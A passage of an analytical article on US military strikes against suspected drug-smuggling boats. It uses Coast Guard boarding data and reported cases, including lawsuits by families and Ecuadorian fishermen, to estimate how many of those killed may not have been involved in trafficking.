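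A boat found empty may still have been carrying drugs. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, told a fact-check published by WLRN, a Florida broadcaster, that a crew may throw its drugs overboard as the Coast Guard approaches. He was discussing the agency's older annual figures, in which the share of searched boats that counted as a successful "drug disruption" rose from 59% in 2021 to 73% in 2024. The Coast Guard's definition of that term is unclear, so those figures may not be comparable with the 81% in the letter. They do suggest that precision can change substantially in a few years, even when the same agency does the searching.

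### How far the figures carry over to the strikes

The strikes may be more accurate than the boardings. Caulkins pointed out that people may demand much more certainty before shooting than before searching. If the military attacked only the boats with the strongest evidence against them and left the others to the Coast Guard, the strikes' precision could be well above 81%. But according to Isacson and Walsh, Southern Command told the Defense Department's inspector general that it couldn't publicly describe how it chooses between attacking a boat and stopping it.

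The strikes may also be less accurate than Coast Guard stops, because the Coast Guard is looking for contraband and the military, if Kaine is right, can attack without evidence of any. Location matters too, but the letter gives no separate figure for the Pacific, where most strikes have taken place. Outside the Caribbean, the Coast Guard stopped 143 boats. Of these, 27 (19%) had no contraband, including 13 (9%) with no apparent crime either. The figure for Venezuela is too uncertain to show whether intelligence is better or worse there, since one more empty boat among the 14 would have raised it from 21% to 29%.

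If each of the 73 attacks disclosed by the end of November hit one boat, then at the Coast Guard's rate roughly 14 boats would have had no contraband on board, and roughly eight of those would also have involved no apparent crime. If the military made a quarter as many mistakes, three or four boats would still have had no contraband. Even if its intelligence were right 99% of the time, there would be a 52% chance that at least one boat was carrying nothing illegal.

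The military could measure its accuracy without killing anybody. Before the Coast Guard boards a suspected boat, the officers who approve strikes could record whether they would attack it and who they believe is on board. The search would then show whether the boat carried drugs and who was on it. A few dozen such tests would provide more information about the strike criteria than all 212 boardings, because the Coast Guard chose those boats by its own rules.

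### Judging a boat and judging the people in it

Human Rights Watch quotes the administration as saying that it attacks "vehicles suspected to be affiliated with designated terrorist organizations". A boat can be affiliated only through somebody who owns it, sails it or sends cargo on it. The claim that everyone on board was a narco-terrorist therefore requires separate evidence about each person, which the Coast Guard's figures don't provide.

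Suppose the military attacks 100 boats and 80 of them are carrying drugs, which roughly matches the Coast Guard's precision. Each boat has a crew of three. One in three crew members on the drug boats belongs to a listed group, and the others are hired hands. Five of the drug boats also carry eight passengers each. The crews of the 20 boats without drugs are innocent. Everyone on board all 100 boats dies.

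| Claim | True cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The boat is carrying drugs | 80 of 100 boats | 80% |
| The person is part of a drug boat's crew | 240 of 340 people | 71% |
| The person belongs to a listed group | 80 of 340 people | 24% |

All three rows use the same intelligence about boats. The last figure is much lower because, in this example, most people on a drug boat are employees or passengers.

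Some of the people on the boat attacked on 2 September may have been passengers. The Intercept reports that boats like it normally have a crew of two or three, and William Baumgartner, a retired Coast Guard admiral, called the presence of 11 people a red flag. At a classified briefing, an officer on the Pentagon's Joint Staff was asked whether some of them could have been victims of human trafficking, and replied, "They could be." The boat came from a poor part of Venezuela where smugglers carry both people and drugs. One of the dead, Luis Martínez, was a local crime boss who smuggled both, according to acquaintances who spoke to the Associated Press. His presence may have been good evidence that the voyage was illegal, but it didn't show whether the others aboard were smugglers or paying passengers.

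The number of people on board was also evidence about the cargo. Carrying eleven people takes up space, uses fuel and makes a cocaine run riskier, so their presence should have lowered the estimated probability that the main cargo was cocaine. The operators had this evidence before they fired because they could see the men clearly.

### What reporters and relatives found

Airwars had names for 26 of the 227 people killed in the first year. Journalists from a group of Venezuelan news outlets identified a bus driver, a motorcycle-taxi driver, a futsal player, and men who fished or worked in the seafood trade. These men had only the lowest-level ties to the drug trade. This supports the idea that many of the dead were hired hands, but the 26 may not be typical of the rest. Some relatives say they have received threats, and families may be more willing to talk to reporters if they believe their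 son was innocent.

Rishi Samaroo and Chad Joseph, two men from Trinidad, told their families on 12 October 2025 that they had found a boat to take them home from Venezuela. Neither has called since. Their families concluded that they died when the United States attacked a boat on about 14 October, and sued the US government in January 2026. If the families are right, the two men were passengers. The strike killed six people, and few other boats in the campaign carried so many.

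Kaine, who has reviewed classified material on the campaign, wrote to Trump in August 2026 that the evidence suggests the United States has killed people who were not involved in drug trafficking. A Southern Command spokesman told The Intercept that every target meets the legal criteria set by the Justice Department. Both statements could be true, because under the rules lawmakers described, a person could meet the criteria without trafficking drugs.

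The military has had a few chances to find out whom it attacked. It announced the rescue of three survivors, none of whom has faced charges. Ecuador released one of them, Andrés Fernando Tufiño, within hours, and officials there said the United States had given them no evidence to hold him. Jacobs said Pentagon officials admitted that they couldn't meet the standard of proof needed to hold or try survivors. The lack of charges is only weak evidence that the men were innocent, since a trial might have exposed secret sources, as a former drug enforcement agent told the *Washington Post*. But it means no court has tested the intelligence behind those strikes.

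In August and September 2026 the military took the crews off five boats it accused of refuelling smugglers, then sank the boats. It said it would hand the crews over to Ecuador. If Ecuador investigates them and publishes the results, that will be the first independent check on people this campaign singled out.

### The fishermen who survived

In November 2026 sixteen Ecuadorian fishermen sued the US government over an attack on their vessel, *La Negra Francesca Duarte II*. They allege that the military mistook them for drug smugglers (ABC News, *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike*, 2026). The men say they were returning from a two-week fishing trip on 17 March when two drones bombed them about 385 nautical miles off Ecuador, badly burning two of the crew (Wilkins, *Ecuadorian Fishers Who Survived ‘Manifestly Unlawful’ US Boat Strikes Sue Trump Admin*, 2026, citing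 the *Guardian*). They say that after they escaped in smaller boats, American personnel tied their hands, hooded them and took them to a detention centre in El Salvador, where they spent several weeks before returning home.

The most important claim for judging the intelligence is that Ecuadorian authorities inspected the vessel shortly before the attack and found no drugs or cartel links. This would not prove the crew innocent, because a boat can take on drugs at sea after an inspection. But it would be much better evidence than a route or a phone contact, and the United States could have asked Ecuador for it. If the inspectors kept a record, the court can check this claim without access to American intelligence.

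Being a fisherman does not rule out smuggling either. Isacson and Walsh cite *New York Times* reporting that some fishermen on these coasts take occasional smuggling jobs, and that traffickers and fishermen often use indistinguishable boats. Residents said whole communities had stopped fishing out of fear. If innocent crews stay ashore while smugglers keep sailing, smugglers will make up a larger share of the boats at sea, and a larger share of strikes would hit them even if the military's intelligence had not improved.

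The lawsuit also raises doubts about the official count. By mid-July 2026 the government had announced only three rescued survivors, so if the sixteen men are telling the truth, its announcements left out at least one attack. The *Washington Post* reported in August that the CIA had carried out strikes on Ecuadorian fishing boats near the Galápagos Islands earlier in the year. Eight crew members of another vessel, the *Fiorella*, have been missing since an apparent attack in January.
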